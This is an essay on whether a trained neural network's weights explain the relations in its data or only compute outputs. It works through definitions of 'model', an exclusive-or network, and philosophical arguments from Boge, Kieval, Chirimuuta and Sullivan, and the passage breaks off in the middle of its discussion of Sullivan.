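# Do a Trained Network's Weights Explain the Relations in Its Data, or Only Compute an Output?

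## What "model", "weights" and "explain" mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, run as software, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start random, and training changes them little by little so that the function's outputs come closer to the examples in a data set. Engineers have trained networks to read handwriting, translate between languages, hold conversations and predict how proteins fold. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. People call a trained network a "model", which suggests that it is a model of something.

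Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a trained network's weights explain the relations in its data. Some hold that the weights explain nothing about the data, and that the network is only software for turning inputs into outputs. Others hold that the network represents part of the world roughly as a frictionless plane represents a real slope, with a great deal left out or distorted. A third group, many of whom study the internal workings of networks professionally, hold that training leaves an algorithm in the weights and that people can recover it. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the word "model", which has at least four senses here.

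### Four senses of "model"

Suppose someone hangs a load of x newtons from a spring and measures the spring's length, y, in centimetres. She expects a straight line with some measurement error, so she writes y = a + bx + e, where e is a random error with a bell-shaped distribution of spread s. The formula covers every straight line, and each choice of a, b and s gives a probability distribution for the length at each load. Statisticians call such a family of distributions a statistical model. *Lecture Notes* (Neupert, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), a machine-learning course for science students, defines a model more loosely as a set of assumptions that allow one to calculate the probability of any event. She then uses her measurements to choose the member of the family that describes this particular spring, say a = 3, b = 2 and s = 0.1, which is called a fitted model.

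In machine learning, "model" usually means the function that training returns. For the spring, this is the rule 3 + 2x, which gives the length under a load x. The philosopher Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, prefers to call this function an "estimator" to avoid confusion, because it estimates the true function that generated the data. An engineer can train one without writing down a family of distributions.

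A scientific model is something people use to stand for a target, the part of the world they want to learn about. Neupert and colleagues give the Bohr model of the atom, the ideal gas and the small aeroplane in a wind tunnel as examples. Models are useful because they allow surrogative inference, which means drawing a conclusion about the target from a fact about its model. An engineer measures the lift on the small aeroplane and concludes something about the large one. The owner of the spring sees the 2 in her formula and concludes that one more newton will lengthen the spring by two centimetres. She may be wrong, since an overloaded spring stretches out of shape and no longer follows the straight line. Her formula is still a model of the spring even then, because, as Duede notes, one has to represent a thing in order to misrepresent it.

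The line y = 3 + 2x is a fitted model, a machine-learning model and a scientific model, which is why the three senses are easily confused. With a large network, a person can be sure of having the function that training returned but unsure whether it represents anything. Neupert and colleagues add that neither scientific nor statistical models are claimed to be "a representation of reality", although they have just defined a scientific model as a conceptual representation of a phenomenon. The two remarks are consistent only if "a representation of reality" means a complete and faithful one, which nobody in the dispute asks for.

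### What the standards bodies mean by it

Official definitions of "model" do not settle whether a trained network represents something or only computes an output. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. In a note on AI systems, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) describes engineers developing a model "to represent data, knowledge, processes, etc." The vocabulary covers "AI model" through separate entries for "AI" and "model", according to a survey by Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. ISO/IEC define a "model" as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical *representation* of a system, phenomenon, process or data, and a "machine learning model" as a mathematical *construct* that generates an inference or prediction from input.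 The second definition, which is the one that fits a neural network, describes a procedure and does not specify what, if anything, the construct is a model of.

Later texts have not removed the ambiguity. A 2025 ISO/IEC specification on testing AI defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge". It lists machine-learning models among the examples and states that "knowledge" here does not imply an act of understanding. ISO's *Machine learning (ML)*, written for the general public, describes a model as "an algorithm or mathematical representation", which includes both senses.

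The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording many laws copy, has moved from defining a model as a representation towards defining it as a procedure. In 2019 it called a model an "actionable representation" of all or part of an AI system's environment, and it used nearly the same words in 2022. Its explanatory memorandum on the revised definition of an AI system (OECD, 2024), as quoted by Sun and colleagues, calls an AI model "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences from inputs". The memorandum still repeats the ISO/IEC phrase about representation, but it also counts plain input-output functions such as decision trees as models. Sun and colleagues suspect that the OECD had noticed that some systems choose actions by a learned rule without representing their environment, and that it broadened the definition to include them.

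In 2025, by contrast, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defined AI models as mathematical representations that "capture, in a set of parameters, the patterns underlying" their training data. Defining models this way presupposes that the parameters capture those patterns, which one side of the dispute denies.

Sun and colleagues favor using "model" to mean a procedure. They use GPT-3 as their example. Its first stage of training rewarded accurate prediction of a large body of text, so at that point one could fairly call it a model of that text. Further training turns such a network into a useful assistant that produces far less offensive language than the text contains. It now resembles the text less, yet nobody in the industry thinks it has become less of a "model". If it is still a model of anything, they write, it is an imprecise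 model of the perfect AI assistant. This is good evidence of how engineers use the word, but it doesn't settle what the weights capture, because a network can drift away from the statistics of its training text and still keep a great many relations it learned from it.

### Weights, architecture and running code

We can write a network as f(x; W), where x is the input, W is all the weights, and f is the architecture, the fixed plan of layers and operations that engineers choose before training. The semicolon separates x, which changes with each use, from W, which training has set.

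In a simple architecture the layers form a stack. Each layer takes the list of numbers coming out of the layer below, multiplies it by a table of weights and passes every resulting sum through a fixed function g:

h_k = g(W_k h_(k-1)), with h_0 = x

A common choice for g is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each sum. Training adjusts the biases too, so they count as weights here. The intermediate values h_k for a particular input are the network's activations.

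A file of weights computes nothing without an architecture, so Sun and colleagues define a contemporary AI model as "trained parameters and their architecture". They leave out activations because these are computed anew for each input. The running code is also distinct from the model. It is a program that computes f(x; W) for a particular x on particular chips. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig similarly distinguish an agent function, which is an abstract mathematical description, from an agent program, which is its concrete implementation in a physical system.

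The function f(x; W) is deterministic, so with exact arithmetic, the same input and weights always give the same output. This is consistent with Neupert and colleagues' description of machine learning as "intrinsically probabilistic". Their network for reading handwritten digits gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9, and the same image always gets the same ten probabilities.

Why, then, does a chatbot answer the same question differently on different days? Mostly because of sampling, a step that comes after the network has finished. A language model computes a score z_i for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The surrounding software converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random:

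p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over j of exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5, and its chance approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Sun and colleagues don't count the temperature as part of the model. Some image generators take random noise as an input, but that noise is part of x, and the same noise with the same request gives the same picture.

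Hardware causes a smaller variation, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order of adding can depend on the chip, the software version and the number of other requests in the same batch. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one scores higher, and all the text after it. Training is also random in its starting weights and the order of its examples, so two training runs normally end with different values of W. Once a run is over, its weights define one fixed function, and the question of what they hold is about that function.

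### A relation in one coefficient, and a relation in none

In y = 3 + 2x, where x is a load in newtons and y is a length in centimetres, a single number, 2, describes how length changes with load. Anyone who knows the units can read the relation from that number, because each additional newton adds two centimetres whatever the load already is.

Now take a staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. An electrician has wired it so that the lamp lights when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or". Let x1 and x2 be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, and take this network:

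h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

y = h1 - 2*h2

There are only four possible inputs.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 - 2*h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise, so the network predicts the light correctly in every case. But no single weight contains the rule. The four weights on the inputs are all 1, as they would be in a network that only adds. The -1 sets a threshold, and the -2 scales a subtraction. Nor does x1 have a single effect that could be looked up, because raising the first switch turns the light on if the second is down and off if it is up.

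A model with readable coefficients doesn't necessarily explain the relation any better. An ordinary linear regression on the same four rows gives y = 0.5, with a coefficient of zero for each switch, which is easy to read but misses the relation. Adding a term for the product of the inputs makes the regression exact: y = x1 + x2 - 2*x1*x2. The network computes the same formula on these four inputs, since h1 equals x1 + x2 and h2 equals x1 times x2. Anyone who works this out can put the rule in words, which is to count the switches that are up and subtract two if both are.

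She needs more than the weights to work this out. She needs to know the architecture, because without ReLU the same weights would compute 2 - x1 - x2, which gives 2 when both switches are down. She also needs to know that inputs are always 0 or 1. Given x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, the original network returns -1, which corresponds to nothing about the lamp. A second network with different weights can also give the same four outputs.

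### Three questions in place of one

Asking whether the weights "explain the relations in the data" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Are the weights a model, in some sense of the word?
2. Do they capture relations in the data, or in the part of the world from which the data came?
3. Do they explain those relations to a person?

The staircase network's weights and architecture are a machine-learning model by definition. They are also a scientific model of the light if somebody uses them as one, which depends on the user as well as on the numbers. Nothing in W is specific to stairs, and the same network could equally well check whether two binary digits differ.

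"Representation" has a similar double use, and Duede names the two uses. A functional representation is an internal state that has a function in the system. In the staircase network, h2 is a functional representation because it is positive only when both switches are up, and the output depends on it for the subtraction. If h2 is held at zero, the network returns 2 instead of 0 when both switches are up. Neuroscientists and AI researchers mostly use the word this way when they talk about a network's "representations". A relational representation is a thing that stands for a target, as the whole network stands for the light. Philosophers of science usually mean this one, and Duede's argument that trained networks are highly idealised models relies on the distinction.

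An internal state can both affect a network's output and correspond to something in the target, as h2 does when it matches the fact that both switches on the staircase are up. Here the table is enough to establish the match. In a network with billions of weights, the match needs its own evidence, because showing that a state affects the output does not show that it corresponds to anything in the target.

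Whether a network captures relations is two questions, one about the data and one about the world behind them, because data can contain relations that the world does not. The staircase table lists every possible case, so a network that fits it gets the light right every time, but real data sets are samples. Neupert and colleagues give the example of a polynomial of degree 9 fitted to ten measurements. Such a curve can always pass through all ten points exactly, so the fit doesn't show that it describes the system that produced them. Photographs can mislead in a different way. Pictures of wild animals tend to have blurred backgrounds, so a network can learn a relation between blur and the label "eagle". The relation is real, but it comes from how the animals are photographed. It would help with the next photograph from the same source but be of little use for studying eagles.

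### Predicting, explaining and opacity

Predicting means saying how an unobserved case will turn out, while explaining means saying why a case turned out as it did, normally by saying what the outcome depends on and what would have happened if that had been different. A forecaster can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer's fall doesn't explain the storm, because jamming the needle wouldn't prevent it. Seismologists can also explain earthquakes by the movement of the earth's plates without being able to give the date of the next one.

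The staircase network predicts perfectly whether the lamp is lit. If someone asks why the lamp is dark when both switches are up, a good answer describes the wiring. Two wires run between the switches, and the lamp gets current only when both switches touch the same wire. When both are up, they touch different wires. The network contains the pattern this wiring produces, but not the wiring itself. The pattern is useful because a person who understands it can predict what flipping either switch will do. How much it explains depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

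A similar-sounding question is why the *network* returned 0 when both inputs were 1. It did so because h2 came on and the output layer subtracted twice its value. Duede calls this kind of interpretation model-directed, in contrast to world-directed interpretations, which are about the target. A heat map of the pixels that most affect a network's classification of an eagle photograph is model-directed, and a reader who takes it as a discovery about eagles has mistaken it for a world-directed interpretation. Duede thinks this happens often and that loose talk of "representations" encourages it.

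Explaining something *to a person* also requires that the person can follow the explanation. A person can work through the staircase network in a few minutes with a pencil. No one can do that with 175 billion weights, although anyone who has the file can inspect each weight and, in principle, check each multiplication. The usual name for this is opacity, which means that people can inspect every step a system takes but cannot grasp how it reaches its results. In Duede's summary, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a system opaque to someone who cannot know all the factors that matter to its behaviour.

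Kathleen Creel, another philosopher, distinguishes three kinds of transparency in computer systems. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the high-level rule the system follows, such as "exactly one is on". Structural transparency means knowing how the code, or here the weights, implements that rule. Runtime transparency means knowing what happened on a particular run, including the effects of its data and hardware, such as rounding differences between chips. Duede holds that deep networks lack algorithmic and structural transparency. The staircase network has both, so neural networks are not always opaque. Opacity depends largely on the network's size and on how good the available tools are for finding its rule.

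Opacity is a relation between people and a system, and it implies very little about what the weights contain. An opaque network might hold a detailed account of its target or only accidental correlations, and the two could look alike from outside. Duede accepts this even though he doubts that networks are detailed representations. He argues that opacity shows only that nobody can establish a network's representational status by direct inspection, so the case has to rest on theory and experiment.

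## The view that weights are only a procedure

The simplest version of this view compares a neural network to an abacus. In *What Neural Nets Really Are* (2017), the statistician William Briggs describes a network with one weight, which multiplies an input y by the weight w to produce an output z. If y is 7 and w is 2, then z is 14. Larger networks have more inputs and more layers, but he thinks none differs from this one in any essential way. To him, it doesn't matter whether the weight came from training "or from the Lord Himself". He calls the process "entirely deterministic", like the working of a sewing machine.

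Briggs argued that networks cannot be intelligent and did not discuss whether they explain data, but his reasoning extends easily to that question. A grocer's abacus gives the right total for apples and pears, but its beads don't explain the price of apples. If a trained network is the same sort of device, its weights don't explain the data either.

### An abacus, an orrery and a climate simulation

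An orrery is a clockwork model of the solar system. Turning its crank drives gears that carry small balls around a larger one, and the number of teeth on each gear determines how far each ball travels. In an accurate orrery, the Earth goes round 1.88 times for each circuit of Mars. The device is deterministic, yet a person can use it to learn about the planets, for example that the Earth overtakes Mars about every 2.1 years. A typical climate simulation is deterministic software, and climate scientists use it as a model of the atmosphere. So the fact that a network is deterministic software doesn't show that it models nothing.

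The orrery differs from the abacus because its maker assigned each ball to a planet and cut the gears to match astronomers' measurements. Where a number came from therefore matters more than Briggs allows, even though it doesn't affect the product of 7 and 2. Unlike a 2 chosen at random, the 2 in the formula for the spring, y = 3 + 2x, carries information about the spring, because a stiffer spring would have led to a smaller number.

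His one-weight network also has no ReLU or similar function. Without one, any stack of layers reduces to a single multiplication, which can't get the staircase light right. In a reply to a reader, Briggs wrote that AI models are like any other statistical model, dangerous only when people forget that they are "the map and not the territory". A map is a representation, so even he doesn't seem to hold the abacus view of what a network can be.

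### Prediction as an aim of its own

Statisticians were arguing about models with unreadable parameters well before deep networks became common. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among people who analyse data. Members of one culture assume that a particular random process produced the data, such as a straight line plus measurement error for the spring. Horton, in *Breiman's two cultures*, points out that interpreting parameters is at the core of this culture. Members of the other culture, which includes deep learning, use algorithmic models and treat the process that produced the data as unknown.

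Breiman was recommending algorithmic models when he distinguished them from data models. He thought that statisticians' loyalty to data models had produced "irrelevant theory" and "questionable conclusions", and Kass (2021) recalls in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman wanted more emphasis on prediction. Breiman also described algorithmic models as potentially more informative, as well as more accurate. The modeller starts by treating the mechanism as unknown, but the fitted function may still reflect it.

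Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguished using data to explain from using data to predict. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, summarises the steps. A researcher who wants to explain starts from a theory, say that poverty damages health, and states a causal hypothesis about poverty and health, neither of which she can measure directly. She then picks things she can measure, such as income and hospital visits, and eventually draws a conclusion or recommends a policy. A researcher who wants to predict applies a statistical model or an algorithm to the data to forecast new cases, and can use any method that produces predictions.

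Explanation and prediction can favour different models of the same data. Suppose a gardener knows from long records that her plants grow to 50 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A new fertiliser adds 1 cm, but she has to estimate its effect from 25 treated plants. Her estimate has a variance of 10²/25 = 4, so using it to forecast the height of the next treated plant adds 4 to her expected squared error. Ignoring the fertiliser and forecasting 50 cm adds only 1² = 1, so she predicts better with the model that leaves out a real cause.

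Good predictions therefore don't prove that a model contains the right causes. This only weakly supports the procedure view, because Shmueli's distinction is about what people build a model to do. A network trained only for prediction could still end up with weights that reflect causes.

### Weights that nobody has given a meaning

The philosopher Florian Boge gave a more careful argument in 2022. A climate simulation begins with a description of the atmosphere, he notes, whereas deep learning begins with a description of data. To show what difference this makes, he uses the equation of an oscillator that gradually comes to rest, which one can write as

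x'' + γx' + ω²x = 0

If x is the position of a mass hanging from a spring, then x' is its velocity, x'' is its acceleration, γ reflects friction, and ω determines how fast the mass bobs up and down. The same equation can describe a chemical whose concentration swings around a baseline. In that case x is the concentration, and the meanings of the other symbols change with it.

Boge compares this with a small network for exclusive or, like the one for the staircase light. Its inputs can stand for switches or for true and false statements, and the meaning of the output changes to match. But nobody gives the weights a new meaning, because they had none. He concludes that a network's interpretation comes entirely from its inputs and outputs. He calls such models instrumental because they can predict well without most of their parts having a meaning.

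Lacking content in this sense is different from being unrealistic. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation consists of black and white counters that move around a board when too few of their neighbours match. It is extremely simple, but each counter stands for a household, so the model offers a possible explanation of how mild preferences could divide a city. Boge puts networks closer to the Rydberg formula for the light that hydrogen emits:

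1/λ = R(1/n1² - 1/n2²)

Here λ is a wavelength, R is a constant, and n1 and n2 are whole numbers. Setting n1 = 2 and n2 = 3 gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. The formula does not explain why hydrogen emits light at that wavelength.

What happened later to Rydberg's formula counts against Boge's argument, I would say, if the argument is about what weights contain.

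Rydberg published his formula for the wavelengths of spectral lines in 1888. In 1913, Niels Bohr interpreted the formula's whole numbers as labels for the orbits an electron can occupy. The numbers had corresponded to something real for 25 years before anyone could say what it was. An uninterpreted weight might also correspond to something real that no one has identified yet.

Boge considers the objection that a network may contain a model of its own, since researchers can link particular units in image networks to edges or colours. He replies that models are tools of conscious agents, and that the internal model doesn't exist until a scientist constructs it. This is reasonable for scientific models, which need users, but it doesn't settle whether the weights capture relations in the data.

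His account of opacity suggests that they do. He distinguishes how-opacity, ignorance of how training changes the function in response to data, from what-opacity, ignorance of what the network has learned from the data. To show that the two are independent, he cites studies that reduce one without reducing the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct output as training went on. They used patterns of dots on a sphere, but many other patterns would have served equally well because they were studying how networks learn.

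Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek found out what a network relied on to pick out simulated particle collisions involving a hypothetical new particle, without interpreting the network's weights. They adjusted the data so that a chosen physical quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer pick out the relevant collisions after they removed the information about its mass. For another version, the network kept some of its accuracy until they also removed a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles.

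Baldi and colleagues had earlier trained networks on a similar task. Physicists usually help such programs by calculating useful quantities in advance, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Other learning methods did much worse without these quantities, but the deep network did almost as well using only the basic measurements. Baldi and colleagues inferred that the network had learned the information in the missing quantities during training, and Boge agrees. He denies only that the network explains the collisions by itself. A physicist still has to work out what the network has learned and connect it to a mechanism, and she may be unable to do so if the discovery requires concepts that physics doesn't yet have.

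### Accurate models of neurons that are hard to understand

*Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) describes two areas of research in which models became more accurate and harder to understand. One is the design of decoders, programs that infer a person's intended movement from the firing of neurons in the motor cortex and move a cursor or robotic arm to match. An early decoder, the population vector algorithm of 1986, assigns each neuron a preferred direction and assumes that its firing falls off along a cosine curve as the intended movement turns away from that direction. The decoder adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires three times as strongly as one that prefers "left", the cursor moves down and slightly left, about 18 degrees from vertical.

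A person can work this out by hand. The algorithm also assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread. Both this and the cosine assumption are false, but researchers still used simple linear decoding of this kind for nearly three decades. Krishna Shenoy's group then trained a recurrent network, which has feedback loops, to do the same job. It was faster and more accurate than the best linear decoder of its type, and it was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons. But its builders could not describe, even roughly, how firing relates to the velocity of a movement.

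Chirimuuta's other case is vision. Early models of cells in the retina and visual cortex add up the light in one part of a cell's receptive field and subtract the light in another. They predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on natural images. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights across a whole image, do much better. One network trained on films of random flicker even predicted retinal cells' responses to natural scenes fairly well.

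Following the philosopher Henk de Regt, Chirimuuta counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. The early models pass this test because researchers could draw them as circuits and write down their functions, their assumptions were explicit, and their mostly linear form made it easy to see what a change in input would do. The networks have none of these advantages. Chirimuuta thinks better tools would narrow the gap but not close it, because even if someone wrote out the function a network computes, it would be nonlinear and have too many terms for a neuroscientist to see what a change in one variable would do.

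She limits the claim to models of the functions that neurons compute, though she expects similar trade-offs wherever researchers try to predict complicated nonlinear systems outside the laboratory. Prediction and understanding sometimes go together. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who predicted the form of the nerve impulse with four variables and a few parameters.

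Crook and Kästner object in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that a model's simplicity is a poor guide to how much people can learn from it about the brain, if "simplicity" means how easy it is to understand. With enough work, neuroscientists may learn more from a difficult model than from an easy one. Crook and Kästner also point out that "opacity" covers two problems. Training doesn't supply an explanation of the function it produces, and the explanation may be complicated once someone finds it. Analysis could supply the missing explanation, and scientists can accept a complicated one.

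Crook and Kästner seem to be right about this. Chirimuuta herself holds that the networks predict better because they come closer to the function the neurons actually compute, and that the simple models give understanding despite being false. Anyone who thinks understanding requires true beliefs will say that the simple models gave less of it than she supposes. Her cases show that prediction can improve greatly without a matching gain in understanding. If anything, they are also evidence that the weights capture something about the neurons.

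### Kieval's argument from missing interpretation

Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that networks in ordinary scientific use fall short of being scientific models. He begins with linear models, whose parameters have meanings, as the 2 in the spring formula does. In a linear model with several inputs, each coefficient gives the effect of one input while the others stay fixed. A formula with ten thousand such terms would be too long for anyone to take in, but each term would keep its meaning, so size alone does not make a network hard to interpret. In a network, many layers of nonlinear functions lie between a weight and the output, and a single unit often responds to a mixture of unrelated properties. There are also usually far more weights than properties in the data. There is therefore no reason to expect a particular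 weight to correspond to a particular feature of the target.

A coefficient can be easy to read and still explain nothing. Suppose that the damage from a fire is D = 10S - 2F, where S is the size of the fire and F is the number of firefighters, and that the dispatcher always sends F = 2S. An analyst whose records contain only F and D will find that D = 3F, since S = F/2 and 5F - 2F = 3F. His formula predicts the damage exactly, and its coefficient seems to show that each extra firefighter adds 3 units of damage, when each one actually prevents 2. The size of the fire is a confounder, which affects both the number of firefighters and the damage, and the analyst can't discover it from F and D alone. This example doesn't refute Kieval's contrast, which requires only that people can interpret a linear model part by part, but the contrast doesn't imply that linear models explain their data and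 networks don't.

Kieval describes the usual way of learning from a network as "M says that P. Therefore, C." M is the model, P is what someone derives from it, and C is a conclusion about the target. For example, a forecaster runs a weather network, gets the output "rain at noon" and concludes that it will rain at noon. The owner of the spring can likewise enter 5 newtons into her formula and read off 13 centimetres. But she can also use the 2 in the formula to work out how the spring responds to any change in load, while the forecaster cannot use any part of the network this way.

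On what philosophers call substantive accounts, a scientific model represents its target through some relation between the two, such as similarity or shared structure, and its users decide which part stands for what. Kieval concludes that on these accounts the bare inference cannot make an ordinary network a scientific model, because the network's users make no such decisions. Emily Sullivan has replied that networks resemble highly idealised toy models, but Kieval answers that people who use toy models do interpret the parts.

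Deflationary accounts require only that people are justified in drawing conclusions about the target from the model, not that the model has any special relation to the target. Kieval takes his version from the philosophers Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, who list five entitlements that a scientific community must secure.

| Entitlement | What it requires | Ordinary network practice, according to Kieval |
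|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Drawing a conclusion about the target from the model | Present, since users read off predictions |
| Characterisation | Interpreting elements of the model in light of background knowledge | Missing |
| Relevance | Judging whether the model, so interpreted, can answer the question | Present, through choices about data processing and architecture |
| Measurement | Justifying how one measures things and sets parameter values | Present, through choices about sampling and input variables |
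| No defeaters | Having no facts that refute the conclusion or undercut its support | No separate verdict |

All five are necessary, so a network that lacks even one is disqualified. But characterisation is hard to single out as the missing one, because two of the others could hardly be in place without any characterisation. Relevance is a judgement about a model that somebody has already characterised, and justifying a measurement takes some interpretation of the variables. It may be fairer to say that users characterise the inputs and outputs and leave everything in between uninterpreted.

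That weaker premise holds, but it concerns how people use the weights rather than the weights themselves. When someone works out that h2 in the staircase network is positive only when both switches are up, she describes what part of the network does without changing any weight. A network can therefore stop being "only a procedure" for its users without further training. Kieval doubts that research on the insides of networks will achieve this for science, because he thinks it mainly explains the network rather than the phenomenon being modelled.

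### The exception for architectures built on theory

Kieval proposes that designers can make up for some of the missing interpretation by building knowledge of the target into the architecture, which he calls indirect characterisation. He doesn't want to exclude networks altogether, because that would mean a large class of successful scientific tools represents nothing. He also doesn't want to count every inference from one thing to another as scientific modelling, because a barometer would then be a model of the storm it helps people predict.

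His example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The distances between any three points in space obey the triangle inequality:

d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C)

If amino acid A is 5 units from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can be at most 11 from C. A generic network might estimate 15, which is physically impossible. Kieval describes AlphaFold2's architecture as requiring its distance estimates to obey this rule, the triangle inequality, but the design only makes this more likely. The network updates its information about each pair of amino acids using the other two sides of the triangles that include the pair. This gives the network an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some kinds of function over others. Kieval argues that when the bias fits what scientists know about the target, they have some reason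 to think that the trained network tracks real structure, even if they cannot say what any weight means.

The example supports a modest version of his claim. The triangle inequality holds for any three points, so it reflects knowledge of space more than of proteins. It rules out impossible shapes but doesn't explain why a chain folds into one possible shape rather than another. Kieval also states the exception in a stronger and a weaker form. He writes that networks represent their targets only when designers build in such knowledge, but also that a generic architecture offers "weaker warrant", which is a difference of degree. The weaker form is easier to defend, because a generic network could learn to satisfy the triangle inequality from examples that do, and researchers could test whether it had.

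## The view that a trained network is a highly idealised model

A highly idealised model, such as the frictionless plane, leaves out or distorts much of its target but still helps people learn about it. Emily Sullivan argued in 2023 that trained networks work similarly, and Duede used a different argument to reach much the same conclusion. If they are right, people can learn about a target from a network even though nobody has given its weights a meaning, and even if its designers built in none of the theory that Kieval asks for.

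### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between a model and its target. She disagrees with the many philosophers who think that simple models give more understanding than complicated ones because people can see how they work.

She begins with Schelling's model of segregation, played with two kinds of coin. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. With eight neighbours, it moves if only two are like itself and stays if three are. After several rounds the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where its own kind is in the minority.

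Schelling wanted to know whether people's preferences could segregate a city without any institutional racism. His checkerboard model offers a how-possibly explanation, which describes causes that could produce an outcome. A how-actually explanation identifies the causes that did produce it, which in this case required evidence from real cities. Some twenty years later, the geographer William Clark tested the model and found limited evidence that preferences contribute to segregation. If he had found that institutional racism caused all of it, the model would not have explained segregation in any actual city, however well people understood its rules.

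People can also learn from a model without knowing everything about how it runs. A program can compute the factorial of 5 by multiplying 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, or by finding the factorial of 4 and multiplying it by 5. A climate scientist whose simulation uses factorials does not need to know which method it uses. But Sullivan accepts that someone who knew only that scattered boards go in and segregated boards come out could not use Schelling's model to explain segregation. She thinks networks are less opaque than that, because engineers know how they trained and tested them and can find out roughly which inputs matter.

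Sullivan's main example is Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They then used it to predict new diagnoses of 78 conditions in 2014 for 76,214 patients, based on their earlier records. Sullivan reports a 15% improvement in accuracy. The network could predict schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult, but it did poorly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient has had the test does little to help predict whether they will develop the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Such decisions can predict a disease without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

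To reduce link uncertainty, she suggests building further statistical models, running clinical trials or following the same people for years. If the network associates a drug with later kidney disease, for example, a trial that assigns the drug at random could show whether it damages kidneys or whether doctors tend to prescribe it to people whose kidneys are already failing. More records of the same kind might never settle this. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships in observational data, so successful prediction does not show that a model has found the right one.

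Sullivan compares Deep Patient with two other networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy, and its developers claim it outperforms dermatologists. Dermatologists already know much about how melanomas look, and they use a mole's appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy, so link uncertainty is low. The developers trained the network mostly on photographs of white skin, so its users can draw conclusions only about people with white skin.

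The other network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers treated this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But link uncertainty is very high here, because the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

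Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty, not opacity, determines how much understanding each network provides. Her comparison supports the claim about link uncertainty but not the claim about opacity. The three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them can't show what difference opacity makes.

### A translation key

In 2023 Sullivan turned to whether networks represent their targets at all. She compared them with toy models, which are simple and highly idealised but still refer to something real. On Schelling's board, unlike in any real city, moving is free, nobody is refused a mortgage, and whether a coin moves depends only on which coins are near it. If a model had to resemble its target closely to represent it, his board would not represent any city.

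Sullivan instead adopts the philosopher James Nguyen's interpretative account, on which a model represents its target if a suitable key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. In a photographic negative, a pale face looks dark, but anyone who knows that the tones are reversed can learn as much from the negative as from a print. The key for Schelling's board has to translate facts about the model into weaker claims about a real city. The coins always end up segregated, but it follows only that mild preferences make a real city prone to segregation.

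For a network, the translation takes two steps. The melanoma classifier works on images of 299 by 299 pixels, each stored as amounts of red, green and blue. Researchers first have to work out which features of an image, such as differences in pigment, led the network to classify a mole as melanoma. They then translate this into a claim about moles, for example that these differences make melanoma more likely. The individual weights don't need meanings of their own, because the key applies to the features. This is a good answer to the objection that a network can't represent anything unless its weights do.

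The first step is difficult, though, and the methods for it are idealised too. One common method approximates the network near a particular input with a straight-line formula. For the staircase network with both switches down, the formula would predict that raising the first switch turns the light on. With only the second switch up, it would predict that raising the first switch turns the light off. Each prediction is correct for its input, but neither gives the rule.

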